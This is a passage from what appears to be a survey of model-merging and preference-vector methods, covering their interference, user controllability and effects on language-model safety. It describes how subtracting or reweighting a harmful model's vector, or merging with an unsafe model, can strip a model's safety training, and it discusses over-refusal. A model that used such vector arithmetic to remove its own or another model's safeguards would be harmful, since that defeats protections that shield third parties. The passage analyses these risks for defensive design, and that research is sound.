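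TIES can also create interference. If a user doubles the second vector's coefficient in the example, the second column's total becomes −5 + 6 = 1, so the elected sign flips and TIES drops the first vector's −5. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a similar effect inside single vectors in *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*. They split each task vector into two perpendicular parts and found that strengthening one changed how TIES merged the other. Plain addition avoids this because it treats every part separately.

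TIES may not help much if the vectors are nearly perpendicular. McClendon merged two agents trained with reinforcement learning on easier and harder tasks, whose vectors had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10. The vectors' signs agreed about as often as expected by chance, and TIES performed the same as another merging method and joint training, within the margin of error.

DARE deletes random entries from each vector and enlarges the rest. If it drops 90% of the entries, it multiplies the remaining ones by 10, so each entry keeps its original value on average. Two vectors then change the same weight only about 1% of the time. Judging by the expansion at the start of this section, this probably doesn't remedy interference by itself. If DARE chooses the entries for each vector independently, the average values of g·v and uᵀHv don't change. The vectors overlap less often, but each overlap involves larger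 changes. DARE may still help when combined with a step like sign election, which treats overlapping changes differently from other changes.

Methods based on task singular vectors work on whole weight matrices. For each layer, they go through these steps:

1. Split each model's change to the matrix into simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and keep the strongest.
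2. Put the input directions from all the models together, and replace them with the closest set of perpendicular directions. Do the same for the output directions.
3. Rebuild each model's change from the new directions and the old strengths, and add the results to the base model.

If two models have the input directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart, the second step turns each outwards by about 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). An input along one of these new directions no longer triggers the other model's change in that layer. Making the input directions perpendicular is closer to disentanglement than making the whole vectors perpendicular, because it concerns how the layer responds to inputs. But the step also separates directions that two preferences share because they agree.

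The comparison by Yang and colleagues is the most relevant evidence, because it used models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On both base models, the singular-vector methods TSVM and RESM improved the average score by at least four times as much as plain task arithmetic. RESM also beat the earlier merging methods in the comparison, including TIES and DARE. RESM gives more weight to models with many unusually large changes in a layer, on the theory that small scattered changes mostly reflect noise in the preference labels. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models and found that this noise built up as the number grew.

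The methods rank differently for unrelated skills. When Wang, Liu and their co-authors merged five LoRA models for mathematics, code and three kinds of question answering, TSVM averaged 56.5, slightly below plain task arithmetic at 57.3. The large advantage of singular-vector methods may therefore be specific to preferences, or to the models Yang and colleagues used. A higher average also doesn't prove that interference fell. For example, RESM's drop in needless refusals could also result from weakening the harmlessness vector.

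Other researchers try to prevent interference during training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes a training penalty that makes the task vectors of image models closer to perpendicular. For preferences, such a penalty might remove both useful and harmful overlap.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No study here has measured both the direct effect and the interaction for the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors, although the experiment would be fairly cheap. It needs the base model, the base model with each vector alone, and the base model with both. For any behaviour score S, the interaction is

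$$I=S(\theta_0+au+bv)-S(\theta_0+au)-S(\theta_0+bv)+S(\theta_0)$$

and the direct effect of v is S(θ₀ + bv) − S(θ₀). Researchers should calculate both separately for ordinary prompts, clearly harmful ones, and borderline ones such as the nurse's question about overdoses. An interaction of +1 on ordinary prompts and −1 on harmful ones would average to zero and look like no interference at all. They should score whole answers and try prompt formats that the models did not see in training.

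The results also need to be compared with those from a random vector of the same length as v, which show how much any change of that size would disturb the model. A direct effect of one vector on the other preference is not necessarily a fault, since a harmlessness vector is supposed to make the model less forthcoming about explosives. The merged model should therefore also be compared with models trained jointly on the same data, using several weightings of the two preferences. If a joint model beats the merged one on both preferences, adding the vectors has lost performance that could have been kept; otherwise, the conflict probably lies in the preferences themselves.

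Each repetition of the training should use a different sample of the preference data, because changing only the random seed produces almost identical DPO vectors. At the speeds that Liang and colleagues report for an 8B model, five repetitions of the four DPO runs would take about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and each joint model would take about one more hour. Applying TIES, DARE and the singular-vector methods to the same vectors could then show whether any of them reduces I or whether they only raise the average score.

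## Do the coefficients give users the control that is claimed?

Even if two vectors never interfered, somebody would still have to choose their coefficients. Liang and colleagues suggest that end users could do this themselves, raising or lowering each preference until the answers suit them. Papers on merging usually call this controllability, a word that covers three separate claims:

- Smoothness: a small change in a coefficient makes a small change in behaviour.
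- Meaning: a setting gives users the balance they had in mind when they chose it.
- Match: the merged model is as good as one that developers trained for that balance.

These papers mostly show that outputs change smoothly as the coefficients change. But a shower tap can turn smoothly and still have its temperature marks in the wrong places, so smoothness isn't evidence that a coefficient means what it is said to mean or that the results match the user's setting.

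### How smoothly the scores move

Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with the helpfulness and harmlessness coefficients each set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, giving 25 merged models. Scores from their two reward models changed smoothly and in the intended directions, and negative coefficients had the opposite effect to positive ones. They suggest using negative values for preferences such as verbosity, where neither direction is wrong. In a finer sweep from 0.5 to 1.5, they found mild trade-offs. Raising the harmlessness coefficient didn't consistently improve helpfulness, and raising the helpfulness coefficient didn't consistently improve harmlessness.

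Liang and colleagues also varied both coefficients together and added CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Within a reasonable range, the vectors did little damage to this knowledge, though the test doesn't measure the quality of longer answers. The preference scores peaked near the default of η = 1. Liang and colleagues say behaviour between 0 and 1 is predictable enough for users to tune, but they leave open how best to choose η.

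Because of the peak, users can turn both preferences down from the default, but they can't expect to get more of each by turning both up together.

Smooth averages can also hide sudden changes. Suppose that each of 100 prompts switches from an answer to a refusal at a slightly different coefficient. The average refusal rate then rises in steps of 1%, which looks smooth on a graph, but the response to each prompt changes abruptly. Kong and colleagues give an example from their gated mixtures, using a question about hacking a computer network. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model gave operational advice. With equal weights, it refused and suggested legitimate security resources, and with all the weight on safety, it only refused. Moving from equal weights to all the weight on safety lowered helpfulness by 0.35 points and raised safety by 0.05 points, on scales from 0 to 1.

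### Adjusting the level of expertise

A clinic may want detailed medical answers, a public forum may want general information, and an insurer may want its chatbot to avoid medicine altogether. In *MEAV*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues tried to meet all three needs with one vector per field. They collected about 38,000 medical, financial and legal questions, each with an expert answer, a generic answer and one that avoided the question. They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a variant of DPO to prefer expert answers to generic ones, and generic answers to avoidance. Each vector is an ordinary task vector, the trained model's weights minus the starting model's, and does not require an opposite model.

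For each field, they looked for coefficients that produced each kind of answer, and GPT-4 classified the model's answers. The last column shows the results when they put the request in the prompt instead.

| Field | Intended answer | Coefficient | As intended, with vector | As intended, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Expert | 0.5 | 100% | 90% |
| Medical | Generic | −0.7 | 60% | 50% |
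| Medical | Avoidance | −1.2 | 75% | 30% |
| Financial | Expert | 0.3 | 100% | 95% |
| Financial | Generic | −0.4 | 50% | 25% |
| Financial | Avoidance | −1.4 | 85% | 20% |
| Legal | Expert | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | Generic | −0.7 | 65% | 35% |
| Legal | Avoidance | −1.4 | 95% | 45% |

All the percentages are multiples of five, so each probably comes from only about 20 answers. Still, the vectors were much better than prompts at making the model avoid a subject, and somewhat better at making it give generic answers. But at the setting for generic medical answers, the other 40% avoided the question, so a forum that wanted general information would turn away many of its users. The middle of the scale was partly a mixture of the levels on either side.

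The same coefficient also has different effects across domains and models. Generic answers needed a coefficient of −0.7 in medicine but −0.4 in finance, and the smaller model Qwen-2.5-3B needed only −0.4 in medicine. The Mistral model already gave mostly expert answers at zero. A negative coefficient does not always reverse a preference. With Shahriar and colleagues' safety vector, a coefficient of 1 raised the share of cases where the model favoured the safe answer from 53% to 93%, but negative coefficients gave mixed results and never made the model consistently favour the unsafe one.

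The medical vector also changed the model's answers in finance and law. At a coefficient of 0.5, it made the model favour expert answers to every financial and legal test question, up from 81% and 78%. At −1.2, the model favoured avoidance for about three-quarters of them. Its preference for safe answers in general conversation hardly changed. The vector seems to represent a general level of expertise more than anything specific to medicine.

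This makes it hard to set the three fields independently. A search over 9,261 sets of coefficients found settings for 22 of the 27 possible combinations of levels across the fields. But Shahriar and colleagues counted a level as achieved if the model favoured it more often than either of the others. One successful setting, meant to produce avoidance in medicine and finance and expertise in law, reached 46%, 42% and 78% respectively, while a jointly trained model reached 100%, 99% and 98%. Another setting produced expert legal answers with a legal coefficient of −0.2, a value that a user seeking legal expertise would be unlikely to choose.

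The search took about 155 hours on one GPU, compared with 1,944 hours to train a joint model for every combination. Shahriar and colleagues therefore describe their method as 12 times faster. That figure leaves out the time spent training the three vectors. If each took as long as a joint run, the method would be about five times faster, and a developer who needed only one combination would save no time.

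### When equal weights are not an equal mixture

Rewarded soups often use the user's preference weights directly as mixing weights. An example with one model weight, x, shows what can go wrong, and it is one coordinate of the example that Xie and colleagues use to motivate *Bone Soups*. Let the rewards be

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-4(x+1)^2$$

Training on r₁ gives x = 1, and training on r₂ gives x = −1. For a user who cares equally about both rewards, the best model is where the slope of their sum is zero:

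$$-2(x-1)-8(x+1)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=-0.6$$

If λ is the share of the first model, the average is at x = 2λ − 1. The user therefore needs λ = 0.2, which gives x = −0.6 and an average reward of −1.6. Setting λ = 0.5 gives x = 0 and lowers the average reward to −2.5.

Unlike the earlier example with two weights, the best model here does lie on the line between the two trained models, so the only mistake is in the choice of λ. The same calculation gives the correct share for any preference weight w on the first reward:

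$$\lambda=\frac{w}{w+4(1-w)}$$

| Weight the user puts on r₁ | Correct share of the first model |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 |

An equal mixture is right for someone who cares four times as much about r₁ as about r₂. A developer could correct for this in the interface, but only after measuring how sharply each reward falls away from its best point.

The example also shows that "equal weight" has no meaning until someone fixes the units of the rewards. Dividing r₂ by 4 leaves both trained models unchanged but moves the best equal-weight compromise to x = 0. Reward models have no natural units, so the meaning of a request for 50% helpfulness and 50% harmlessness depends partly on how a developer scaled the scores.

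Experiments show the same problem, including Kong and colleagues' search for the best λ for each prompt. *RecSoup* (2026), which merges recommendation models, reports that learned coefficients consistently gave larger hypervolumes than using the preference weights as coefficients. *From Parameter to Representation* (2025) tested an earlier method that lets users choose the balance between eight image tasks. The method was often most accurate on a task at a setting other than the one that gave that task the most weight.

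A common measure of control cannot detect such errors. *Merge and Guide* (2025) defines a controllability score by whether rewards come in the same order as the preference weights, so that a user who asks for more helpfulness than another user gets more. In the one-weight example, using λ = w would get a perfect score because raising w always raises r₁ and lowers r₂, even though every setting except 0 and 1 would be wrong. Xie and colleagues report a perfect controllability score of 1.00 for rewarded soups on two measures of summary quality, although their hypervolume was about half that of Xie and colleagues' own method.

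Combining two preferences can also produce an answer that a user wouldn't expect from either setting. Liang and colleagues asked their model how to design the escape in a video game about robbing a convenience store. With the harmlessness vector alone, the answer was that a real robber wouldn't get away, followed by an idea for a game in which players look for hidden paths to an exit. With the helpfulness vector added, the answer was that one can't design a game with any cruel behaviour, "simulated or otherwise". Adding helpfulness made the answer to a harmless request less helpful, though this is only one prompt.

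### When a control is worth having

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a merge matches a trained model. Tsoi and Dönmez used MODPO, which trains one model for each chosen balance of two objectives. Before testing merges, they asked which pairs of objectives need an adjustable balance.

They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities and took two measurements before any preference training. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs for which the two labels favour different answers. The correlation shows whether the reference model's more helpful answers also score higher on the other quality. They then trained models at five or six balances for each pair of qualities. The last column counts the balances at which both qualities improved.

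| Quality paired with helpfulness | Who labelled the data | Conflict rate | Correlation | Balances where both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 3% | 0.98 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | People | 7% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | People | 20% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | People | 23% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter answers | People | 77% | 0.16 | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 |
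| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 16% | 0.88 | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |

With human labels, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every balance. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 even lowered the helpfulness score slightly, from 0.702 to 0.668. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a control for such a pair would offer users a false choice. For short answers, where the labels usually conflict, the models showed a clear trade-off.

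With GPT-4's labels, the measurements predicted that the qualities would improve together, but the second quality got worse at every balance. Many of these models wrote very long, repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, they were 59% shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Average scores for helpfulness, honesty and instruction following were then above the reference model's at every balance, but truthfulness was still lower.

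Much of the apparent conflict therefore depended on how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the shorter answers were better or whether the reward model just penalizes repetition, since the same reward model scored both sets. In another experiment, they trained the second reward model only on pairs with conflicting labels. This moved instruction following closer to a trade-off with helpfulness but didn't produce one, so the conflict rate alone doesn't determine whether a trade-off appears.

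### Merging neighbours and training directly

For their second study, Tsoi and Dönmez trained Alpaca-7B at six balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, with helpfulness weighted at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then tried to reach the balances in between without further training, either by using the nearest existing model or by averaging the two neighbouring models. For comparison, they also trained a model directly at each of these intermediate balances. The table gives the scores for the directly trained and merged models, where a higher harm score is worse.

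| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness, direct | Helpfulness, merged | Harm, direct | Harm, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

The merged models differed from the directly trained ones by 1.14 points, averaged over both scores. The gap was 1.69 when picking the nearest of six models and 2.40 when picking from only three. These averages leave out the balance of 0.5, where the set of three already contains the direct model. Compared with picking the nearest of six, merging had a much smaller gap for harm (1.18 against 2.32) but a slightly larger one for helpfulness (1.11 against 1.06). Tsoi and Dönmez detected no difference between the merged and direct models in 5 of 10 comparisons, compared with 2 of 10 for the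 nearest model. They point out that this doesn't prove the models are equal.

Across the six models, helpfulness ranged from −2.24 to 8.48 and harm from −2.37 to 13.20. The merged models therefore missed by about 10% of the range for helpfulness and 8% for harm, while the six weights were spaced 20% of the scale apart.

A gap between the merged and direct models doesn't always mean that the merge was worse. At 0.1, the merged model was less helpful than the direct one but also much less harmful. The direct models look erratic. The one trained at 0.9 was both less helpful and more harmful than the one at 0.8, which scored 5.80 and 11.76. The same was true of 0.7 compared with 0.6, and of 0.1 compared with 0.2. Every merged model scored between its neighbours, so averaging could not reproduce these irregularities.

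Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with only one random seed. Two direct runs at the same balance might differ by as much as a merge differs from either. The confidence intervals don't cover this because they reflect only variation between prompts. Repeating the direct runs with different seeds would show how close a match to expect.

The merges were also easy, because each combined equal shares of two models trained on neighbouring balances of the objectives. A rewarded soup with the same objectives would have to interpolate all the way between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained only for harmlessness. Preference vectors at η = 1 extrapolate beyond the trained models. The result supports using merges to fill small gaps between jointly trained models, but it is much weaker evidence that merging can replace joint training.

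### Searching for coefficients

If users can't be expected to find good coefficients, software could look for them. AdaMerging, for example, learns them automatically. Liang and colleagues argue that such methods are less suitable for interactive use because they need more computation or careful tuning. The learned coefficients are also optimized for the developer's chosen goal, so a user with a different goal needs a different search.

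A search can instead look for many good compromises at once. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, call their method MOBO-Merge. It works in a loop:

1. Merge the models with a few different settings and test each result on every objective.
2. For each objective, fit a statistical model that predicts the score at untried settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
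3. Test the setting that should enlarge the Pareto front most, on average over the uncertainty.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The experiments tested versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on instruction following, mathematics and code. The loop ran for 100 steps on 30% of the questions in each benchmark, and the other 70% were used to check the best settings. MOBO-Merge reached a larger hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons.

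The benefit of guided search over random search depended on the number of coefficients. With one coefficient, random search was as good on Qwen and nearly as good on Llama. With two, the number needed for a pair of preference vectors, guided search gained 2% on Qwen and 17% on Llama. It more than doubled the hypervolume when Agarwal and colleagues merged three Llama models with separate coefficients for four blocks of layers. For helpfulness and harmlessness alone, a simple grid may be enough. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that performance can change sharply with the coefficient even when simply averaging two models. However, their models came from separate public projects and had probably diverged more than models trained briefly on preferences.

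Users would have better control if they compared the results of a front of tested models instead of choosing coefficients. For example, a user could choose a model that refuses 5% of ordinary questions and answers 2% of dangerous ones. It would no longer matter that a coefficient of 0.5 has different effects in medicine and finance. But this works only if the scores measure what users care about.

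### Why reward-model scores are weak evidence

For preferences, the scores nearly always come from reward models. Liang and colleagues scored their sweeps with reward models trained on the same collection of preference labels as the models being scored. The smooth curves therefore show that the vectors move answers towards what those labels favour, including any bias in them. If annotators tended to favour longer answers, the vector would make answers longer and the reward model would score them higher, so the graph would appear to show better control.

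Kong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, where they used the same rewards to guide the search and to measure its success. On one task, a language model judge agreed closely with their reward models, which is somewhat reassuring. The repetition experiment by Tsoi and Dönmez is less reassuring, because changing how the models generated text reversed the apparent effect of training on honesty.

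The evidence includes no human judgements of the coefficients themselves. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people compared the default setting with other methods but did not compare two settings of the same model, so the study can't show whether people notice or like a change from 0.5 to 1.

### Serving many users at once

The control has to work when thousands of users set it differently. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so keeping all 25 models from the first sweep by Liang and colleagues in memory would take about 400 GB. Giving each user different weights would also take more computation, because servers could no longer pass many users' requests through the same weights together.

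LoRA adapters make this much easier. Since each update is a product of two thin matrices, BA, a server can leave the updates separate and apply each user's coefficients as it computes a layer's output:

$$W_0h+\eta_1B_1(A_1h)+\eta_2B_2(A_2h)$$

Here h is the layer's input and W₀ is the shared weight matrix. The result is exactly what merging would give, but the coefficients can differ between users in the same batch. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and adapters of rank 64, each adapter adds about 3% to the arithmetic. The overhead in practice also depends on the software. Full fine-tuning doesn't produce thin matrices, so a developer would have to compress its vectors first or offer only a few fixed settings.

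Another advantage of fixed settings is that a developer can test five models thoroughly before release, but can't test every point on a continuous scale.

### A test with real users

A convincing study would start with people who want different things, such as nurses, parents and novelists. Each would describe the answers they want, choose a setting for the coefficients, and bring their own questions. They would then compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

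To test smoothness, the researchers would show participants answers to the same question from neighbouring settings and ask how different they are. Large jumps on individual questions would count against the claim even if the average changed steadily. To test meaning, they would compare each participant's chosen setting with the default and with settings on either side. People who choose well should prefer their own setting even on new questions. Some participants should secretly get a control that does nothing, since people may feel in control just because they have something to adjust.

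Testing whether a combined model matches one trained directly for the same balance of preferences requires training models for a sample of the chosen balances, with several random seeds each. The study should also include the base model with the user's wishes written in the prompt. If people like those answers just as much, the vectors add little for them.

The study would need only about 200 people for each main comparison. If 60% of people prefer their own setting to the default, about 200 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Each judgement should come from a different person, because several from one person aren't independent. Most participants should ask ordinary questions, but some should ask borderline ones, where a small change in a coefficient is most likely to turn an answer into a refusal.

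## Does safety survive when models are combined?

A bad setting for harmlessness is more serious than a bad setting for verbosity because it can get somebody hurt. Combining models can increase or reduce safety. Researchers have used vectors to restore safety that a model had lost, but they have also merged a safe model with a less safe one and got an unsafe model.

### Adding lost safety back

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the new data are harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five ordinary datasets, covering general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, as well as code and mathematics. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the share of harmful answers on their own 550-question test from 2% to an average of 34%.

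Their repair, RESTA, starts by training another copy of the original model on harmful answers. Subtracting this copy's weights from the original's gives a safety vector s. They assume that ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful change τ and also removes some amount λ of s, so they add s back with a coefficient γ:

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}+\tau-\lambda s,\qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\gamma s$$

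Nobody can observe λ, so the experiments use γ = 0.5 throughout. If γ is less than λ, some safety is still missing. If γ is greater than λ, the repaired model should be more cautious than the original.

On three other benchmarks, RESTA cut harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA training (with the help of DARE) and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. Task performance fell by 2.41% and 0.47%, respectively. Most of the 2.41% loss comes from a coding test, where the score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164. The repair was weaker in other languages. For example, on a Chinese translation of the paper's own test, harmful answers after LoRA training fell only from 55% to 38%.

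Later results were less favourable. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested RESTA on the same Llama-2 model and mathematics benchmark as Bhardwaj and colleagues, who had found no loss of accuracy. This time, RESTA removed about half of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

SafeMERGE repairs only the layers that seem to need it:

1. For each layer, subtract the pretrained model's weights from those of the safety-trained chat model. The difference shows which directions that training changed.
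2. Measure how closely the layer's fine-tuning update follows those directions.
3. If the match is below a threshold, average the update with one from a model trained to give safe answers to harmful questions. Leave the other layers alone.

The first step is imprecise because chat training also teaches helpfulness. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a harmful copy to avoid exactly this problem.

The table averages Djuhera and colleagues' results over four models and two tasks, school mathematics and medical questions. The third repair, from *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), merges the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning and needs no safety data.

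| Model | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.7% | 12.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 70.3% | 23.2% |
| RESTA | 62.4% | 13.4% |
| Safety examples mixed into the fine-tuning data | 70.3% | 12.0% |
| Merging the models from before and after | 67.0% | 14.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0% | 8.9% |

RESTA lost more than four-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. SafeMERGE never lowered accuracy by more than about 0.4 points, and on average it left the models safer than they were before fine-tuning. The main comparison doesn't count refusals of harmless questions, though, so some of that extra safety could be over-caution. Mixing in safety examples, a form of joint training, also did well.

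### Merging in a commercial model

*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere built a model with 111 billion parameters by merging. Cohere trained six experts, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long documents and answering from retrieved sources. After supervised fine-tuning, it merged them by weighted averaging, then trained six new experts from the merged model and merged those. Task vectors offered no significant improvement over averaging.

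Staff chose the mixing weights by hand, helped by a search and about 500 measurements. Raising an expert's share usually improved its own domain, but the damage to other domains was much harder to predict. To find conflicts, staff tried merges that left out one expert at a time. They also gave each expert a little data from the other domains, much as *Bone Soups* gives each model a little of the other rewards.

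After the second merge, Cohere trained the whole model further to improve its style and repair faults that merging had caused. This last stage had the biggest effect on how safely and helpfully the model responded. Merging can therefore be part of building a safe product, but this case is weak evidence that safety survives a merge without further training.

Cohere gave users no coefficient to set. Business customers for whom it runs the model can choose between two safety modes, which work through instructions in the prompt. The contextual mode allows factual discussion of sensitive subjects, and the strict mode avoids them. Cohere also released the model's weights for research, and it cannot control the instructions people give those copies.

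### When one ingredient is unsafe

Hammoud and colleagues made the opposing case in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They merged safety-trained models with domain experts using several popular methods and found that the merged models picked up misalignment along with expertise. Their remedy is to treat safety as another skill, generating example questions and answers for both safety and the expert domain and tuning the merging coefficients to do well on both. This can only pick the best of the available merges, so it fails if none of them is safe.

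Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, give figures for the problem and a different remedy. They suspect that merging damages safety because the same weights matter for both safety and skills. Their method has three steps:

1. Locate: for each task, find the weights that most affect the loss, both in the pretrained model and in the fine-tuned one.
2. Elect: keep only the weights that are important in both.
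3. Disjoint: drop any weight that more than one task has selected, then add what remains of the task vectors.

If the selected weights are 1, 2 and 3 for safety and 3 and 4 for mathematics, neither vector changes weight 3. TIES would apply the larger of the two changes to that weight.

The table shows merges of an instruction-following model with a mathematics model. Harmful answers are from the benchmark HarmBench and accuracy is from GSM8K.

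| Model | Llama-3: harmful | Llama-3: accuracy | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model | 21.5% | 81.1% | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics model | 42.0% | 79.0% | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| TIES | 35.8% | 55.4% | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED-Merging | 21.0% | 49.9% | 16.0% | 50.3% |

On Mistral, LED-Merging produced a model far safer than either of the models it combined, but no more accurate on GSM8K than the instruction model. Without the third step, accuracy was 72.9% and harmful answers rose to 63.0%. The third step therefore improved safety but removed nearly all of the mathematical gain.

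On Llama-3, merging was pointless for this purpose because the instruction model was already about as safe as the LED-Merging result and scored 31 points higher in mathematics. Ma and colleagues say that their method preserves 95% of usefulness, which doesn't fit these figures. They also found that some merged models couldn't follow instructions at all, and point out that any safety score for such a model would be superficial.

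### What certified routing certifies

In PaSM (November 2026), a router that picks a merge for each prompt can replace the user's best fixed merge only if it passes a test on held-out prompts. Tian and colleagues resample those prompts 500 times and each time calculate the router's average gain, weighted by the user's preferences. The router passes if the gain is above zero in at least about 95% of the resamples.

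The certificate therefore covers only an average gain over another merge. It doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is safe, that the fixed merge was safe to begin with, or that safety improves. Suppose a user gives truthfulness a weight of 4/6 and the other two qualities 1/6 each. A router that gains 6 points of truthfulness and loses 12 points of safety has a weighted net gain of 2, so it could pass.

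The safety score also treats a needless refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad, so a router that fixed three needless refusals and added two harmful answers would count as an improvement. Each pair of models had only 100 safety prompts, half of them harmless, which is too few to detect rare but serious failures. When safety had more than half of the total weight, PaSM beat the fixed merge by 0.57 points out of 100, a real but small gain. A developer who wanted a safety guarantee would need a separate test for harmful answers, with a limit that applied regardless of gains elsewhere.

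### A control that works in both directions

All these methods assume the developer wants a safe model. Preference vectors also let whoever sets the coefficients decide whether the model is safe. Like RESTA, Liang and colleagues' method requires a harmful model. A developer can delete that model afterwards, but the vector still records the difference between harmful and harmless behaviour. Song and Zheng warn that the same arithmetic can remove safety as well as add it.

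Removing safety this way doesn't always work, as Shahriar and colleagues found with their safety vector. But a provider still has to make sure that every setting it offers is safe, because someone who wants harmful text needs only one that produces it.

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can let users raise the harmlessness coefficient above its default but never lower it. This would stop the simplest misuse, but other vectors affect harmlessness too. The counselling and honesty vectors, for example, lowered harmlessness without any change to its own coefficient. The provider therefore has to test combinations. Four coefficients have 16 combinations of highest and lowest values, and the worst behaviour may lie somewhere between these extremes. Cohere found that merging takes little compute and that evaluating each merge is the bottleneck.

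Nobody can enforce a range on weights that people run themselves. Defenders of open weights can answer that removing safety is already easy, since even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) calls the public pretrained model a "safety floor" and argues that merging a chat model back towards it adds no new risk. In its tests, safety on a toxicity benchmark fell to about the pretrained model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

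That evidence supports the claim for the merges tested, but the floor doesn't hold for every merge. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, an instruction model gave harmful answers 28.3% of the time and a coding model 15.5%, but combining them with task arithmetic produced a model that gave harmful answers 37.0% of the time. Another weakness in the argument is that fine-tuning takes data and some skill, while changing a published coefficient takes neither. A provider that wants to release weights can reduce this risk by publishing one finished model and keeping the vectors and the harmful model private.

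### Who should set the range

Pluralists think the people who use a model should have a large say in how cautious it is, because no single level suits everyone. Cohere's strict mode avoids the subject of self-harm, which may suit a shop's chatbot but would make the model useless to a crisis charity. Refusals also harm people, such as a nurse who can't get an answer about an overdose. A company that sets one level for everybody imposes its judgement on people in many countries who never agreed to it.

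One argument for putting safety first is that a user's choice of settings can harm people outside the conversation. A fraud victim has no control over the fraudster's settings, so the user's consent can't justify the risk. Users may also choose badly for themselves. For example, if anyone can change the settings, a fourteen-year-old can choose one meant for nurses.

These answers are strongest for different kinds of harm, so they conflict less than they seem to. Users have a good claim to decide about swearing, tone and frank discussion of their own health, but a weak one to decide how much a model helps with hurting others. The minimum safeguards against such help shouldn't be left to the provider alone either, since a provider can lose customers by being strict. Regulators or independent bodies could set that minimum, and the organisation that deploys the model could then choose settings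 that meet it, because it is better placed to know whether its users are nurses or children.

A single harmlessness coefficient can't express this division. The vector comes from one label that covers every kind of harm, so a user who lowers the coefficient to get franker medical answers may also get more help with fraud. Developers could train a vector for each kind of harm, but Shahriar and colleagues' medical vector also changed answers about law and finance. Until someone shows that such vectors can be kept from affecting other domains, the safer design is to let users adjust style and detail, fix harmlessness for each product, and give verified professionals a separately tested model.
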